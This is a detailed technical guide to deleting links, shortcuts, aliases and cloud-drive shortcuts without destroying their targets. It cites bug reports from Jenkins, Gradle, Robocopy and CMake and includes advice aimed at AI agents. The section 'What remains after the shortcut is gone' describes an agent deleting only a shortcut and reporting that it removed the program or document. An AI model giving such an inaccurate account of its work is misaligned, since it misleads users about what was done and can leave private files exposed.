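| `del link` in the command prompt | Junction or folder symlink | Deletes the files in the target; the link remains |
| `del link` in the command prompt | File symlink | Removes only the link |
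| `Remove-Item link -Force`, PowerShell 3.0 | Junction | Historical: deleted the target's file after a warning |
| `Remove-Item link -Force`, PowerShell 5.1 | Junction | Removes only the link, after a warning; adding `-Recurse` skips the warning |
| `Remove-Item link`, with or without `-Recurse`, PowerShell 5.1 | Folder symlink | Fails; link and target remain |
| `Remove-Item link`, with or without `-Recurse`, PowerShell 7 | Junction or folder symlink | Removes only the link |
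| `[IO.Directory]::Delete('link')` | Junction or folder symlink | Removes only the link |
| Delete in Explorer, Windows XP and earlier | Junction | Historical: deleted the target's contents |
| Delete in Explorer, Windows Vista and later | Junction | Removes only the link, in individual tests |
| Cut and paste in Explorer, Windows 10 | Junction | Moves the target's contents and leaves the junction behind |

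The recommended commands below don't depend on the version of PowerShell. A mounted volume has the same reparse tag as a junction but needs a different command.

| Object | In the command prompt | In PowerShell |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | `rmdir "C:\full\path"` | `[IO.Directory]::Delete('C:\full\path')` |
| Folder symlink | `rmdir "C:\full\path"` | `[IO.Directory]::Delete('C:\full\path')` |
| File symlink | `del "C:\full\path"` | `[IO.File]::Delete('C:\full\path')` |
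| Mounted volume | `mountvol "C:\full\path" /D` | `mountvol 'C:\full\path' /D` |

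## Deleting Windows shortcut files and macOS aliases

A deletion command treats a Windows shortcut or a macOS alias like any other small file. If `Desk` holds a shortcut and an alias to `Reports`, these commands remove them and leave the real folder alone:

| Object | Command |
|---|---|
| Shortcut, in the Windows command prompt | `del "C:\Desk\Reports.lnk"` |
| Shortcut, in PowerShell | `Remove-Item -LiteralPath 'C:\Desk\Reports.lnk'` |
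| Alias, in the macOS Terminal | `rm -- "/Desk/Reports alias"` |

Microsoft documents that deleting a shortcut doesn't delete its target. Apple's support page *Create and remove aliases on Mac* says the same only of items in the Dock and the Finder sidebar, which are also aliases. FileInfo's *How to create an alias in OS X* (2015), a minor source, says it of aliases in general. A better reason to trust it is that the Mac's file system treats an alias as "just another file", according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Links and aliases* (2025). A trailing slash after an alias's name is therefore harmless. The command `rm -r "/Desk/Reports alias/"` fails because the alias isn't a folder, whereas the same command with a symlink can delete the target's files.

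On Windows, a bigger risk is confusing a shortcut with a folder of the same name. File Explorer hides the `.lnk` ending even when the user has chosen to see file extensions, so a shortcut called `Reports.lnk` and a folder called `Reports` can both appear as `Reports` in the same place. If a user asks an agent to delete "the Reports shortcut" and the agent leaves off the ending, its command would act on the folder. The agent should list `Desk` first and use the full name from the listing.

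### How a shortcut finds its target

A shortcut file starts with a header whose flags show which optional parts follow, according to Microsoft's format specification, *2 Structures*. One part lists an identifier for each step on the way to the target, so a shortcut can lead to a printer, which has no file path. Another part holds details such as the label and serial number of the target's disk, which Windows uses if the path has changed (Microsoft's *SHELL_LINK_DATA_FLAGS enumeration (shlobj_core.h)*).

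A shortcut to a target on an NTFS disk also records an object identifier (Microsoft's *Tracking Shortcuts*). A file keeps this identifier after being renamed or restored from a backup, but a copy doesn't receive it (Microsoft's *Distributed Link Tracking and Object Identifiers*). The link-tracking service can therefore distinguish a moved original from a copy. It can also find a target moved to another computer, according to Microsoft's *IShellLinkA::Resolve method (shobjidl_core.h)*.

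If tracking fails, Windows searches for a likely match, which can be the wrong file. A user in *Desktop shortcut opens wrong file* (2014) tested this on Windows 8.1:

1. The user put a file called `Memo.txt` on drive `D:` and another with the same name on an encrypted drive, `N:`.
2. The user made a shortcut to the file on `N:` and moved it into the folder on `D:`. It still opened the file on `N:`.
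3. The user locked `N:` and opened the shortcut again. This time it opened the file on `D:`.
4. The shortcut's properties now gave the path on `D:`. Windows had rewritten the shortcut.

The original file still existed but was inaccessible. A shortcut can also store a relative path, which may be why Windows searched the shortcut's folder. An agent that resolved this shortcut to find and delete its target would have deleted a file the user never linked to.

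Reading the stored path avoids the search:

```
PS> $shell = New-Object -ComObject WScript.Shell
PS> $shell.CreateShortcut('C:\Desk\Reports.lnk').TargetPath
C:\Reports
```

Despite its name, `CreateShortcut` opens an existing shortcut, and it writes nothing unless the program also calls `Save`. The target path read from the shortcut is good enough to show to a user, but it can still be wrong for a program to use. When 64-bit software makes a shortcut to `C:\Program Files\Contoso\Contoso.exe`, 32-bit software that reads it gets a path in `C:\Program Files (x86)`, according to Microsoft's *How can I get the original target of a shortcut* (2023). This happens because Windows stores the path relative to the program folder, which is different for 32-bit and 64-bit software. If both versions of Contoso are installed, that path leads to the 32-bit version instead of the 64-bit one.

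### How an alias finds its target

A modern Finder alias is a file containing a bookmark, Apple's format for lasting references to files. Mac programs also use bookmarks for their "Open Recent" menus. A bookmark stores the target's path, inode number and other details such as its creation date, along with information about the disk.

*Aliases and Bookmarks are smarter than you think* (The Eclectic Light Company, 2019) reports tests in which aliases often rejected a substitute file at the target's old path, presumably because the other stored details didn't match. An alias is therefore less likely than a symlink to resolve to the wrong file. Apple's retired documentation suggests that an alias accepts any file now at the old path, and Apple hasn't published the exact rules.

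A thread on Apple's developer forum, *URLByResolvingAliasFileAtURL*, describes a failure much like the one with `Memo.txt`. Suppose a user makes an alias to `/Reports` beside that folder, then moves the alias into `/Desk`, which contains a different folder called `Reports`. Finder opens `/Reports`, but a program that calls the function in the thread's title gets `/Desk/Reports`. Kevin Elliott, an Apple engineer, reproduced the problem and explained that the function gives priority to a matching name near the alias. Finder and the function are supposed to agree, and Elliott asked the developer to file a bug report. Until Apple fixes the bug, a user who checks an alias in Finder can't be sure that a program will reach the same folder.

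Resolving an alias can also change it. In the Eclectic Light Company's tests, resolving an alias after its original had been moved to the Trash changed the alias's saved path to the one in the Trash. A cleanup program that resolves aliases and deletes their targets could therefore destroy a file that the user could still have recovered.

### Telling an alias from a symlink on a Mac

Finder puts the same small arrow on aliases and symlinks, and its Get Info window calls both "Alias", as The Eclectic Light Company's *How to tell the difference between copies, clone files, and hard links* (2025) points out. So a user who asks an agent to delete an alias may be looking at a symlink. The name isn't a reliable guide either. Finder's Make Alias command adds the word "alias", but an alias made by dragging the original to another folder while holding Option and Command normally keeps the original's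 name, and anyone can rename the file later.

In a terminal, the first character of each line in a long listing separates them. The example below follows a listing that Jean, in *macOS difference of file alias vs unix link*, posted from macOS 10.15:

```
$ ls -l /Desk
total 8
-rw-r--r--@ 1 ana  staff  936 Dec  1 10:00 Reports alias
lrwxr-xr-x  1 ana  staff    8 Dec  1 10:00 reports-link -> /Reports
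```

The `l` marks the symlink. The alias has a hyphen, like every ordinary file, so the listing doesn't prove that it is an alias. Its first 16 bytes are better evidence, according to the format notes in *Mac::Alias::Format*:

```
$ xxd -l 16 "/Desk/Reports alias"
00000000: 626f 6f6b 0000 0000 6d61 726b 0000 0000  book....mark....
```

To identify an alias, programs usually query macOS instead of reading the file's bytes. Apple provides the `isAliasFileKey` property for this, but Gabriel Zachmann reported on an Apple mailing list in 2016 that it was also true for symlinks. A program should therefore check `isSymbolicLinkKey` as well to tell the two apart.

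| | Alias | Symlink |
|---|---|---|
| Label in Finder | "Alias", with an arrow | "Alias", with an arrow |
| First character in `ls -l` | `-` | `l` |
| `isAliasFileKey` | True | True |
| `isSymbolicLinkKey` | False | True |
| What it stores | A path, an inode number and other details | A path |
| After someone renames the target | Usually still works | Breaks |
| `rm -r` with a slash after the name | Fails; deletes nothing | Deletes the target's contents |

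### Programs that resolve the pointer first

The remaining danger is software that resolves a shortcut or alias and then deletes the path it gets back. In *Deleting a lnk file from the desktop*, a user of the programming tool Xojo wanted to remove a shortcut and lost the program it led to. With the names changed, the code was:

```
Var item As FolderItem
item = SpecialFolder.Desktop.Child("Contoso.lnk")  // now Contoso.exe
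If item.Exists Then item.Delete
```

On the second line, `Child` follows the shortcut, though it looks as if it only finds a file by name. `item` therefore already refers to the program when the third line deletes it. Another user suggested `TrueChild`, which doesn't follow the shortcut, and that solved the problem. Xojo's reference now lists a second parameter for `Child`, `followAlias`, which is true by default, so `Child` still follows shortcuts unless the programmer sets it to false.

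The equivalent mistake with an alias, in Apple's language Swift, is easier to see:

```swift
let alias = URL(fileURLWithPath: "/Desk/Reports alias")
let item = try URL(resolvingAliasFileAt: alias)  // now /Reports
try FileManager.default.removeItem(at: item)
```

The second line is again the one to look for. The third line deletes `/Reports` and its three files without confirmation, whereas `removeItem(at: alias)` would have deleted only the alias. The second line uses the Swift form of the function from the Apple forum thread, so if there is a folder called `Reports` beside the alias, this code could delete that folder instead.

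Sometimes the system resolves a shortcut or alias before the program receives a path, even if the program has no code to resolve it. If a user picks a shortcut in a standard .NET file dialog, the program gets the target's location by default (Microsoft's *FileDialog.DereferenceLinks Property*). Apple's dialog does the same with aliases unless the programmer sets `resolvesAliases` to false. An older Windows dialog returns the shortcut itself if the programmer sets no filter for file types, but can return the target if there is a filter, according to Microsoft's *OPENFILENAMEA structure (commdlg.h)*. Ohanaware (2021) found that an alias dropped onto a program's icon also arrived already resolved. In any of these cases, a cleanup tool that asks the user to choose what to delete could delete the target instead of the shortcut or alias.

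TortoiseSVN, an established version-control tool that adds commands to File Explorer, has made this mistake too. In *Bug Report*, Scott (2006) selected a shortcut in TortoiseSVN and chose Delete, and the tool removed the program that the shortcut launched. This is only one report, about a version now twenty years old, and Scott could probably restore the program because it was in the repository.

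A more recent bug in Cygwin deleted files even though nobody had tried to delete a shortcut. *Deleting a directory with the same name as a shortcut deletes everything* (Skog, 2022) describes creating a folder called `foo` and an empty file called `Foo.lnk`, then running `rm -rf foo`, which deleted every file in the current folder. Cygwin can store symlinks as `.lnk` files, so it also looks for such a file when it looks up a plain name. In a reply to the report, Brown (2022) traced the bug to a wrong return value in that lookup and posted a fix the next day. Agents on Windows often run Unix commands through tools like this, and an old copy may still have the bug.

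An agent can avoid most of these problems by deleting shortcuts and aliases with the shell commands at the start of this section. If it has to use a program's own delete function, it should first print the path that the function will receive. For a shortcut, that path should end in `.lnk`.

### What remains after the shortcut is gone

Agents can also make the opposite mistake of deleting a shortcut and reporting that they removed the program or document. Suppose a user says "get rid of Contoso" and the agent deletes `Contoso.lnk` from the desktop. The result looks right because the icon disappears, but Contoso is still installed and may still start with the computer. Deleting `Contoso.exe` as well wouldn't uninstall it properly, because its settings and other files would remain. The agent needs to run the program's uninstaller or tell the user, "I deleted the desktop shortcut to Contoso.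 The program itself is still installed."

Falsely reporting that a document was deleted can expose private information. For example, a user who is about to give away a laptop might ask an agent to delete a tax return from the desktop. If the icon is a shortcut and the agent deletes only the shortcut, the tax return is still on the disk, and the user no longer has the icon as a reminder that it's there.

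A shortcut doesn't prove that its program is installed. Windows Installer, Microsoft's system for installing software, can create a shortcut first and install the program when someone opens the shortcut. Microsoft's *A shortcut gives me a weird path for a program shortcut* (2025) explains that software that looks up such a shortcut's target gets the path of a placeholder in `C:\Windows\Installer`. The placeholder has the real program's file name, such as `WINWORD.EXE`. In early tests, Windows returned the real path, which required installing the program first, so software that only listed the Start menu triggered one installation after another. An agent that deletes the `WINWORD.EXE` placeholder removes neither the shortcut nor Word itself, despite the file name.

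An icon on a Mac desktop may be the original file rather than an alias. Dragging a file to the desktop while holding Option and Command creates an alias, but dragging it from another folder on the same disk without those keys moves the file itself. If a user meant to create an alias but didn't hold those keys, deleting the supposed alias deletes the only copy of the file.

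## Deleting shortcuts in cloud drives

In a cloud drive, one deletion can remove files for people who have never used the agent's computer. Suppose Ben owns the folder `Reports` and its three files, and shares them with Ana, who can edit them. Ana sees `Reports` among her own files and tells her agent to delete it. She probably only wants to remove it from her list, but Ben could lose the folder too.

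The command's name doesn't reliably show what it will do. If Ana selects `Reports` on the service's website and chooses "Delete", OneDrive deletes it for everyone, while Dropbox normally only removes it from her account.

### Google Drive

Programs refer to an item in Google Drive by an identifier instead of a path. A shortcut has an identifier of its own and stores its target's in `targetId`, part of a field called `shortcutDetails`. Both are long strings of letters and digits, so an agent can't tell by looking which one it has. It has to request the details. In this example, `S123` is the shortcut and `T456` is the real folder:

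```python
item = drive.files().get(
    fileId="S123", supportsAllDrives=True,
    fields="id,name,mimeType,shortcutDetails").execute()
```

```
{'id': 'S123', 'name': 'Reports',
 'mimeType': 'application/vnd.google-apps.shortcut',
 'shortcutDetails': {'targetId': 'T456',
   'targetMimeType': 'application/vnd.google-apps.folder'}}
```

The `mimeType` line shows that the item is a shortcut. The request has to specify the fields to return, because Drive otherwise returns a default set. For a file listing, the default includes `mimeType` but not `shortcutDetails`, according to Google's guide to trashing and deleting files.

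To remove the shortcut, the agent passes the shortcut's own identifier:

```python
drive.files().update(
    fileId=item["id"],  # S123, the shortcut
    body={"trashed": True}, supportsAllDrives=True).execute()
```

If the second line used `item["shortcutDetails"]["targetId"]` instead, the same call would try to move the real `Reports` to the trash. This mistake is easy to make because a program needs the target's identifier to list the files in the folder, and may then reuse it when deleting the shortcut.

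The `delete` method takes the same identifier but skips the trash. According to Google's reference for the method, deleting a folder also deletes everything inside it that the user owns. Other people's files are not deleted. If Ana created a file in `Reports` and Ben deletes the folder, Drive moves Ana's file to her My Drive (her personal storage area), according to Google's help on finding lost files.

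If Ana's agent tries to trash `T456`, Drive returns the error `insufficientFilePermissions`, because the folder is Ben's. The agent should then first check which identifier it passed. The error can also occur because Ana can't delete a shortcut that she made inside one of Ben's folders. The shortcut takes its owner from the folder, as a reply in the forum thread *Shortcut behavior if original deleted* explains.

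Ownership gives less protection in a shared drive, where files belong to the drive and not to individual users. Anyone with the "organizer" role on the parent folder can permanently delete a colleague's file. The field `ownedByMe` is empty for these files, so the agent should read `capabilities.canTrash` and `capabilities.canDelete` instead. These fields show what the account can do, which may be far more than the user asked for.

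A shortcut's name doesn't reliably identify its target either. A new shortcut gets its target's name, but according to Google's developer guide, renaming one later doesn't rename the other. Suppose Ben renames `Reports` to `Reports 2025` and makes a new folder called `Reports`. Ana's shortcut is still called `Reports` and still leads to the old folder, so an agent that looks for the shortcut's target by name would find the new folder instead.

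When Ana opens a file through the shortcut, she is opening the original. If she owns it and moves it to the trash, other people can still open it until Drive deletes it permanently, according to Google's help page on deletion. If she doesn't own it, they keep their access even after she empties her trash. So a non-owner using the website can appear to delete a file that is still there for everyone else, and an agent shouldn't report that file as deleted.

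When someone trashes or deletes the original, the shortcut remains but no longer works. In the thread *Shortcut behavior if original deleted*, a disgruntled employee at one organization had deleted several files that colleagues always opened through shortcuts, and nobody knew where the originals had been. The advice was to search the administrator's log of Drive activity. Before removing a shortcut, an agent should save the `targetId`, just as it would save the path stored in a symlink.

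Some users have shortcuts they never made. Drive used to allow one file to be in several folders, but in 2022 Google began replacing all but one of the file's locations with shortcuts, according to Google's *Learn how shortcuts replace files & folders stored in multiple locations*. Users couldn't opt out. Someone who remembers the old arrangement may mistake the original and the shortcut for two copies and ask an agent to delete either one. Searching Drive for `is:replaced` finds the affected items.

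### OneDrive and SharePoint

OneDrive users can add shortcuts to folders that other people share with them, including folders in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for team sites, but not to single files. After Ana adds a shortcut to `Reports`, it appears among her own folders.

According to Microsoft's *Add shortcuts to shared folders in OneDrive*, "Remove shortcut" takes a shared folder out of the user's own OneDrive, but the user can still open it from their list of shared items. Deleting the folder removes it from everyone's OneDrive, and the folder's owner has to restore it.

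Deleting `budget.txt` inside the folder also removes it for everyone. If Ana's agent does this on the website, the file goes to Ben's recycle bin, and only Ben can restore it. If Ben is on holiday, the file stays missing until he gets back, and it may have been permanently deleted from the bin by then.

The safe way to remove a OneDrive shortcut in File Explorer is to right-click the folder and choose "OneDrive", then "Remove shortcut". Microsoft warns that pressing the Delete key instead can delete some or all of the folder's files if any of them is open. Deleting the shortcut from the left navigation pane while its subfolders are showing removes the folder and its contents for everyone.

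When users tested ordinary deletion in 2022, one lost only the shortcut, but another lost the files the shortcut pointed to. The first user had earlier seen a shortcut lose its special icon after sync errors, mistaken it for a duplicate folder, and started deleting it. The next day, the team's SharePoint site sent notices of deleted files.

Microsoft's warnings concern File Explorer, but a recursive deletion in a terminal is probably worse, because the sync program presumably can't distinguish it from Ana deleting each file on purpose. An agent that can only run shell commands should ask her to remove the shortcut herself.

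OneDrive doesn't leave a broken shortcut behind when the original folder is deleted or no longer shared. If Ben stops sharing `Reports`, it disappears from Ana's OneDrive. If he deletes it, she may get a message that the folder "was removed from your OneDrive". According to Microsoft's *Restore deleted files or folders in OneDrive*, this message means that someone deleted a shared folder. Ana can't restore it. If she gets no message, the missing folder is only weak evidence that Ben deleted it, because he may just have changed who has access.

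### Dropbox

A shared Dropbox folder appears directly in each member's account, so there is no separate shortcut to delete. A member can instead leave the folder, and Dropbox's help page gives two ways to do it. To leave temporarily, the member chooses "Delete" for the folder on dropbox.com and can rejoin later. To leave permanently, the member opens "Manage permissions" and chooses "Remove my access", and can then rejoin only with a new invitation. The folder's owner keeps the files in both cases.

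Deleting files inside the folder, however, removes them for every member, according to a Dropbox moderator's reply to Shelley25 in *If I have edit rights on a shared folder*.

Deleting the shared folder itself, `/Reports`, makes Ana leave it, but deleting something inside it, such as `/Reports/budget.txt` or the subfolder `/Reports/2026`, deletes Ben's data. This difference could explain what happened to a user in *How can I leave a shared folder*, who followed Dropbox's instructions for leaving temporarily and saw a warning that the deletion would remove the folder for everyone with access. The user may have selected a subfolder, though this isn't clear from the question. An agent that sees such a warning should cancel, find the top of the shared folder and use "Remove my access" if the user wants to leave permanently.

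A program can leave a shared Dropbox folder by deleting its path. A Dropbox moderator called this "unmounting" the folder in a reply to Nue in *Deleted files are automatically restored*. Dropbox's API also has a separate call for this, `unmount_folder`, and the user can mount the folder again later, according to Qodex's *unmount_folder*, a copy of the API reference. `unmount_folder` is a better choice for an agent because it takes a shared folder's identifier instead of a path. A mistake in a path could delete a subfolder for everyone, but `unmount_folder` can't refer to an ordinary subfolder.

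If the owner of a shared folder wants it gone for everyone, the University of Michigan's *Dropbox* guide says to unshare the folder before deleting it, and to leave unticked the box that would let other members keep a copy in their own accounts.

Nue tried to unshare and delete a Dropbox folder in a program, but the folder came back. Unsharing takes time, and Dropbox adds the folder to the owner's account again when it finishes. Nue solved this by waiting for the unsharing to finish and the folder to reappear before deleting it, and retrying if Dropbox returned the error `too_many_write_operations`. An agent that checked for the folder immediately after deleting it could have reported success before the folder reappeared.

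### What the sync programs put on disk

Each service has a program that syncs a folder on the user's computer with the cloud. An agent working in that folder sees ordinary paths, and the same cloud shortcut can appear there in several forms.

Google Drive for desktop represents a shortcut to a folder as a `.lnk` file on Windows and as an alias or symlink on a Mac. According to Google, this file or link leads to a folder called "shortcuts-target-by-id", which holds the target. The `.lnk` file, alias or symlink can be deleted like any other, with the same care to avoid a slash after a symlink's name. An agent should stop if the path it is about to delete goes through the "shortcuts-target-by-id" folder, because a deletion there acts on the originals. The folder's name can vary slightly, and on many computers it is `.shortcut-targets-by-id`.

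OneDrive shows a shortcut as a folder in File Explorer and Finder, so the symlink and junction tests described earlier may not detect it. Changes to Microsoft's servers have recently made some shortcuts appear as `.url` files, which open a web page. Microsoft expects them to turn back into folders automatically. An agent could plan a cleanup while `Reports` is a small `.url` file, then find Ben's whole folder there when it carries out the plan.

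According to Dropbox's help page of April 2026, Dropbox on macOS and Linux syncs user-created symlinks as links, but not the files they lead to if those files are outside the Dropbox folder. On Ana's second computer, a synced link to `/Reports` leads to whatever is at `/Reports` on that machine, so an agent there can't assume that the target is the same folder. Dropbox doesn't sync symlinks or junctions on Windows.

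Until mid-2019, Dropbox followed symlinks and uploaded the files they pointed to. It kept those uploads in folders whose names end in "(Symlink Backup Copy)", but it no longer updates them when the originals change. A user who deletes the originals and relies on these copies could lose more than seven years of changes.

The sources disagree about how OneDrive handles links. Microsoft's *Restrictions and limitations in OneDrive and SharePoint* states that OneDrive doesn't support syncing through symlinks or junctions. An answer in *OneDrive*, a Microsoft Q&A thread, agrees that OneDrive doesn't "natively" support them, but adds that it syncs the file or folder the link points to. If that is right, the cloud contains what looks like a spare copy of the target, and deleting that copy could cause the sync program to delete the real files through the link. Although this is only one forum answer,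 and unsupported behavior can change without notice, an agent should check for a local link before deleting an apparent duplicate from OneDrive's website.

Rclone, a third-party command-line program for copying files between cloud services, follows Google Drive shortcuts by default. In *Rclone resolves Google Drive Symlinks by default*, a user copied a folder containing one document and a link to an outside folder, expecting rclone to skip the link, but it copied the outside folder and its contents too. `rclone purge` removes a folder shortcut without deleting its target, but deleting files through a drive that rclone has mounted deletes them from the linked folder.

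### How a local deletion reaches other people

Suppose Ana's agent runs `rm` on `budget.txt` in her synced copy of `Reports`. `rm` doesn't use the computer's trash, so the local copy is gone immediately. The sync program then sends the deletion to the cloud, and the file disappears from the computers of Ben and everyone else who syncs the folder. If Ana's laptop is offline, the deletion syncs when it reconnects, perhaps hours after the agent has finished.

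OneDrive and Dropbox work this way for people who can edit a shared folder. In Google Drive, the outcome depends on who owns the file. Stony Brook University's *Recovering Deleted Files from Google Drive and Restoring Previous Versions* explains that when users move a file they own to their computer's trash, Drive also moves it to the online trash.

The computer's own bin is an unreliable backup even for files deleted in File Explorer or Finder, because files that OneDrive keeps only online never go there. According to Microsoft's instructions for the Mac, OneDrive may ask the user to confirm when many files are deleted at once. Deleting three files from `Reports` probably wouldn't trigger this.

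Removal of a OneDrive shortcut also syncs, but only to Ana's other computers, where the folder disappears too. She may think the agent has deleted the files, so the reply should mention that they are still in Ben's OneDrive.

### Freeing space in the cloud

Deleting the contents of a shared folder may remove someone else's files without freeing any space for the user. In OneDrive, a shared folder counts only against its owner's storage, so Ana's agent could delete everything in `Reports` and she would have no more room than before. In Dropbox, a shared folder takes up space in her account too, but she can get that space back by leaving the folder, without deleting anything.

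Google Drive counts files in the trash toward the storage limit until someone deletes them forever. An agent that moves Ana's own files there and finds the drive still full should ask her before emptying the trash, because that would also destroy anything else she had put there and might want back.

### Effects and recovery periods

The periods in this table applied in 2026, and any of them may change. Dropbox last updated its list on September 25, 2026.

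| Service and action | Effect on the owner | Effect on others | How long recovery is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Drive: move a shortcut to the trash | Keeps the original | Keep their access to the original | 30 days for the shortcut |
| Google Drive: owner moves the original to the trash | Original moves to the trash | Can open it until permanent deletion, but shortcuts to it break | 30 days |
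| Google Drive: `delete` with the target's identifier | Loses the original | Lose access | No trash copy |
| OneDrive: "Remove shortcut" | Keeps the folder | Keep the folder | No limit; the user can add the shortcut again while the folder is shared |
| OneDrive: delete a shared folder or a file inside it | Loses it, but can restore it | Lose it and can't restore it | 30 days for personal accounts; 93 days for work or school accounts, unless an administrator has changed this |
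| Dropbox: leave a shared folder | Keeps the folder | Keep the folder | Can rejoin after leaving temporarily; needs an invitation after leaving permanently |
| Dropbox: delete a file inside a shared folder | Loses it, but can restore it | Lose it; members who can edit may be able to restore it | 30 days on Basic, Plus and Family; 180 on Professional, Essentials, Standard and Business; 365 on Advanced, Business Plus, Enterprise and Education |
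| Dropbox: "Delete permanently" | Loses the file | Lose the file | None |

The recovery period can be shorter than the table shows. According to Microsoft's 2024 instructions for personal accounts, OneDrive deletes the oldest items after three days if the recycle bin is full. A large deletion could fill the bin by itself. Companies can also set Dropbox to delete certain files permanently before the usual period ends.

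Recovering deleted files may depend on someone else's account, not the user's. In January, MissButters (2026) asked on Dropbox's forum about files from a friend's folder that had been missing for longer than the 30-day recovery period of a Plus account. An experienced user replied that MissButters couldn't recover them. The friend might be able to, but only if her account already had an add-on that extends the period to a year, since buying it afterwards doesn't bring back older deletions. If an agent has deleted someone else's files, it should tell the user right away so that the owner can restore them in time.

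## Deleting a folder that contains links

When an agent deletes a folder at a user's request, it also deletes any links inside, including ones neither of them knew about. A correct tool removes the links and leaves their targets alone. Several widely used tools have instead followed the links and deleted the target files, mostly on Windows and often without an error message.

### A safe recursive deletion

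The safe method fits in a few lines of pseudocode, where "link" means a symlink or a junction:

```
delete(path):
    item = look_without_following(path)
    if item is a link:
        remove_link(path)
    else if item is a folder:
        for each name in list_names(path):
            delete(path + "/" + name)
        remove_empty_folder(path)
    else:
        unlink(path)
```

The link test has to come before the folder test, because a junction can pass both. The function also tests the path it starts from, so `delete("/Desk/reports-link")` removes only the link.

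`remove_empty_folder` fails if anything is left in the folder. This is useful because another program may have added a file since the listing, and the agent should look at what remains before it tries a more forceful way to delete the folder.

One wrong answer from the link test is enough to destroy a target. Broady found an example in Jenkins, a server that builds and tests software automatically. Jenkins can wipe a job's working folder before each build, and the code that did this came down to:

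```java
if (!isSymlink(dir))
    deleteContentsRecursive(dir);
deleteFile(dir);
```

The logic is correct and worked on Linux. On Windows, `isSymlink` relied on Java's test for symlinks, which returns false for a junction. Jenkins therefore treated the junction as a folder, listed the files in the target, deleted them all and then removed the junction. Broady lost a cache of downloaded code this way. Jenkins already had a function that recognized junctions, but the code called Java's test first and used its result. Broady proposed calling the Jenkins function first.

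This mistake can look like a successful deletion. Rosa reported in *Contents of Junctions are getting removed by the clean working directory feature* that the cleanup in Bamboo, another build server, finished with no errors. It had removed the junction and left the target folder in place, but empty.

Broady also noted that a Java program can identify a junction by checking `isOther` as well as `isSymbolicLink`. *Support junctions on NTFS*, a fix for Apache Maven, another Java build tool, recognizes a junction only if `isDirectory` and `isOther` are both true. Both were true for junctions until August 2025, when Java's developers changed `isDirectory` to false, according to Burkhalter (2025), in *BasicFileAttributes.isDirectory and isOther return true for NTFS directory junctions*. Broady's test still works after that change, but Maven's would miss junctions again unless someone has updated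 it.

In Python, an agent should call the standard function `shutil.rmtree` instead of writing its own loop. Older versions mishandled junctions, but by 2021 the function treated them like symlinks, according to *shutil.rmtree follows junctions on windows* (Sun, 2021).

A program that can't identify what kind of reparse point it has found should not follow it. A Go developer argued for this rule, calling attempts to follow reparse points during a recursive walk "a recipe for problems". The rule can leave some real folders undeleted, because they carry reparse points too, and the call that removes a folder link fails on a real folder with files in it. That is a much smaller problem than deleting the contents of a link's target.

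### Gradle

Gradle is a build tool used mainly for Java and Android software, and its `clean` task deletes a project's build folder. Muschko (2013), in *Delete task type should support deleting symlinks*, passed on a request for an option to delete links without deleting their targets. One supporter of the request took some time to work out "why gradle kept deleting my development files", which the package managers npm and bower had linked into the project. Gradle's developers marked the request as fixed in March 2016, for version 2.13.

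The fix didn't help everyone on Windows. In *Gradle Delete task follows NTFS junction points when followSymlinks=false*, a user of version 2.14.1 on Windows 7 put a junction in the build folder, ran `clean` and lost everything in the target. Gradle replied that it had no support for symlinks on Windows and that adding it wasn't a high priority. In *Is "clean.followSymlinks" supposed to work yet?*, a user of version 3.3 on Windows 8 lost source code after Terraform, a tool for setting up servers, put a link to it in the build folder. Setting `followSymlinks` to false made no difference.

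The most detailed report, *Project.delete and Windows 10 fall edition*, came after the autumn 2017 update to Windows 10. It includes a script that creates a folder containing two symlinks, one to a file and one to another folder, and then has Gradle delete the folder containing the symlinks. On Windows, the linked file survived, but Gradle emptied the linked folder before removing the symlink. On Linux, both targets kept their contents. The reporter saw the fault in Gradle 3.1 and 4.4.1.

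That is one user's report, and nobody replied to it. The update may not have caused the fault. The user guessed that a Windows update earlier that year had let people without administrator rights create real symlinks through Cygwin, so more people could have run into an old bug. The cause probably differs from the one in Jenkins, because Java's test recognizes folder symlinks.

These accounts don't show what current versions of Gradle do on Windows. An agent can find out by running a script like this one on dummy files before using `clean` in a project that contains links.

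### Robocopy

Robocopy is Microsoft's command-line tool for copying folders. According to Microsoft's documentation, its `/PURGE` option deletes anything in the destination that no longer exists in the source, and `/MIR` also does this when it mirrors the source.

*Robocopy /purge inconsistent behavior* (Jwillsey, 2024) describes a backup that deleted original files through junctions. For years, Jwillsey had backed up drive `D:` to drive `Y:` with `/PURGE` and `/SJ`, which copies a junction as a junction, so the backup contained junctions to the original files on `D:` and on a third drive, `M:`. Jwillsey then accidentally renamed a folder on `Y:`. Because no folder on `D:` had the new name, robocopy deleted the renamed folder at the next backup. It followed the junctions inside and deleted the original files on both drives. Jwillsey was trying to recover terabytes of data when writing the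 post, which got no replies.

Cadzow's *Robocopy*, a page by an Australian IT firm, describes the same behavior with `/MIR`. In its example, `E:\Backup\Documents` is a junction to `E:\Documents`, and the source has no `Documents` folder. Robocopy then deletes everything in `E:\Documents`. According to Cadzow, the `/XJ` option makes robocopy ignore junctions in the source but apparently not in the destination. Two independent accounts make the danger more credible than one would, but neither includes a fix or lists the affected Windows versions.

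After a loss like this, it is safest to recover the files before running the backup again. The originals no longer exist on `D:`, so `/PURGE` would delete any remaining copies on `Y:`.

Cadzow recommends searching the destination for links and running robocopy only if there are none. Its command searches for the labels `<JUNCTION>` and `<SYMLINK>`, so it misses folder symlinks, which `dir` labels `<SYMLINKD>`. Running `dir /AL /S E:\Backup` finds all three kinds of link.

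### CMake

The user who lost a junction's files to CMake, in *CMake "remove_directory" command is inconsistent on Windows*, also tested symlinks, and tested both kinds of link inside a larger folder. The results depended on which path CMake received:

| Path given to `remove_directory` | Files in the target | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| A folder symlink | Deleted | No error reported |
| A junction | Deleted | No error reported |
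| A folder containing a folder symlink | Remain | CMake deleted the outer folder |
| A folder containing a junction | Remain | CMake removed the junction, then failed; a second attempt would delete the outer folder |

CMake evidently checked whether the items inside a folder were links, but did not check the path it was given. As a result, deleting a link directly was more dangerous than deleting the folder that contained it. The user reproduced this in versions 3.12.0 and 3.14.1 through 3.14.4.

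CMake's *Peculiar behavior with FILE(REMOVE_RECURSE ...) and junction points* describes a different result, which another user got with a related command in version 3.12.1. CMake left the target alone, but it turned the junction into an ordinary empty folder and kept the outer folder, without an error. An agent that then saw the empty folder could easily conclude that it had emptied the target. Running the command again removed both folders.

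CMake's developers fixed part of this in August 2019, after version 3.15.2. If the starting path is a symlink to a folder, the changed code removes only the symlink (CMake, 2019). According to the release note, the command no longer deletes the linked folder's contents (CMake, 2019). But the new tests run only on Unix-like systems, and the note doesn't mention junctions, so the fix is weak evidence about how the command treats junctions on Windows.

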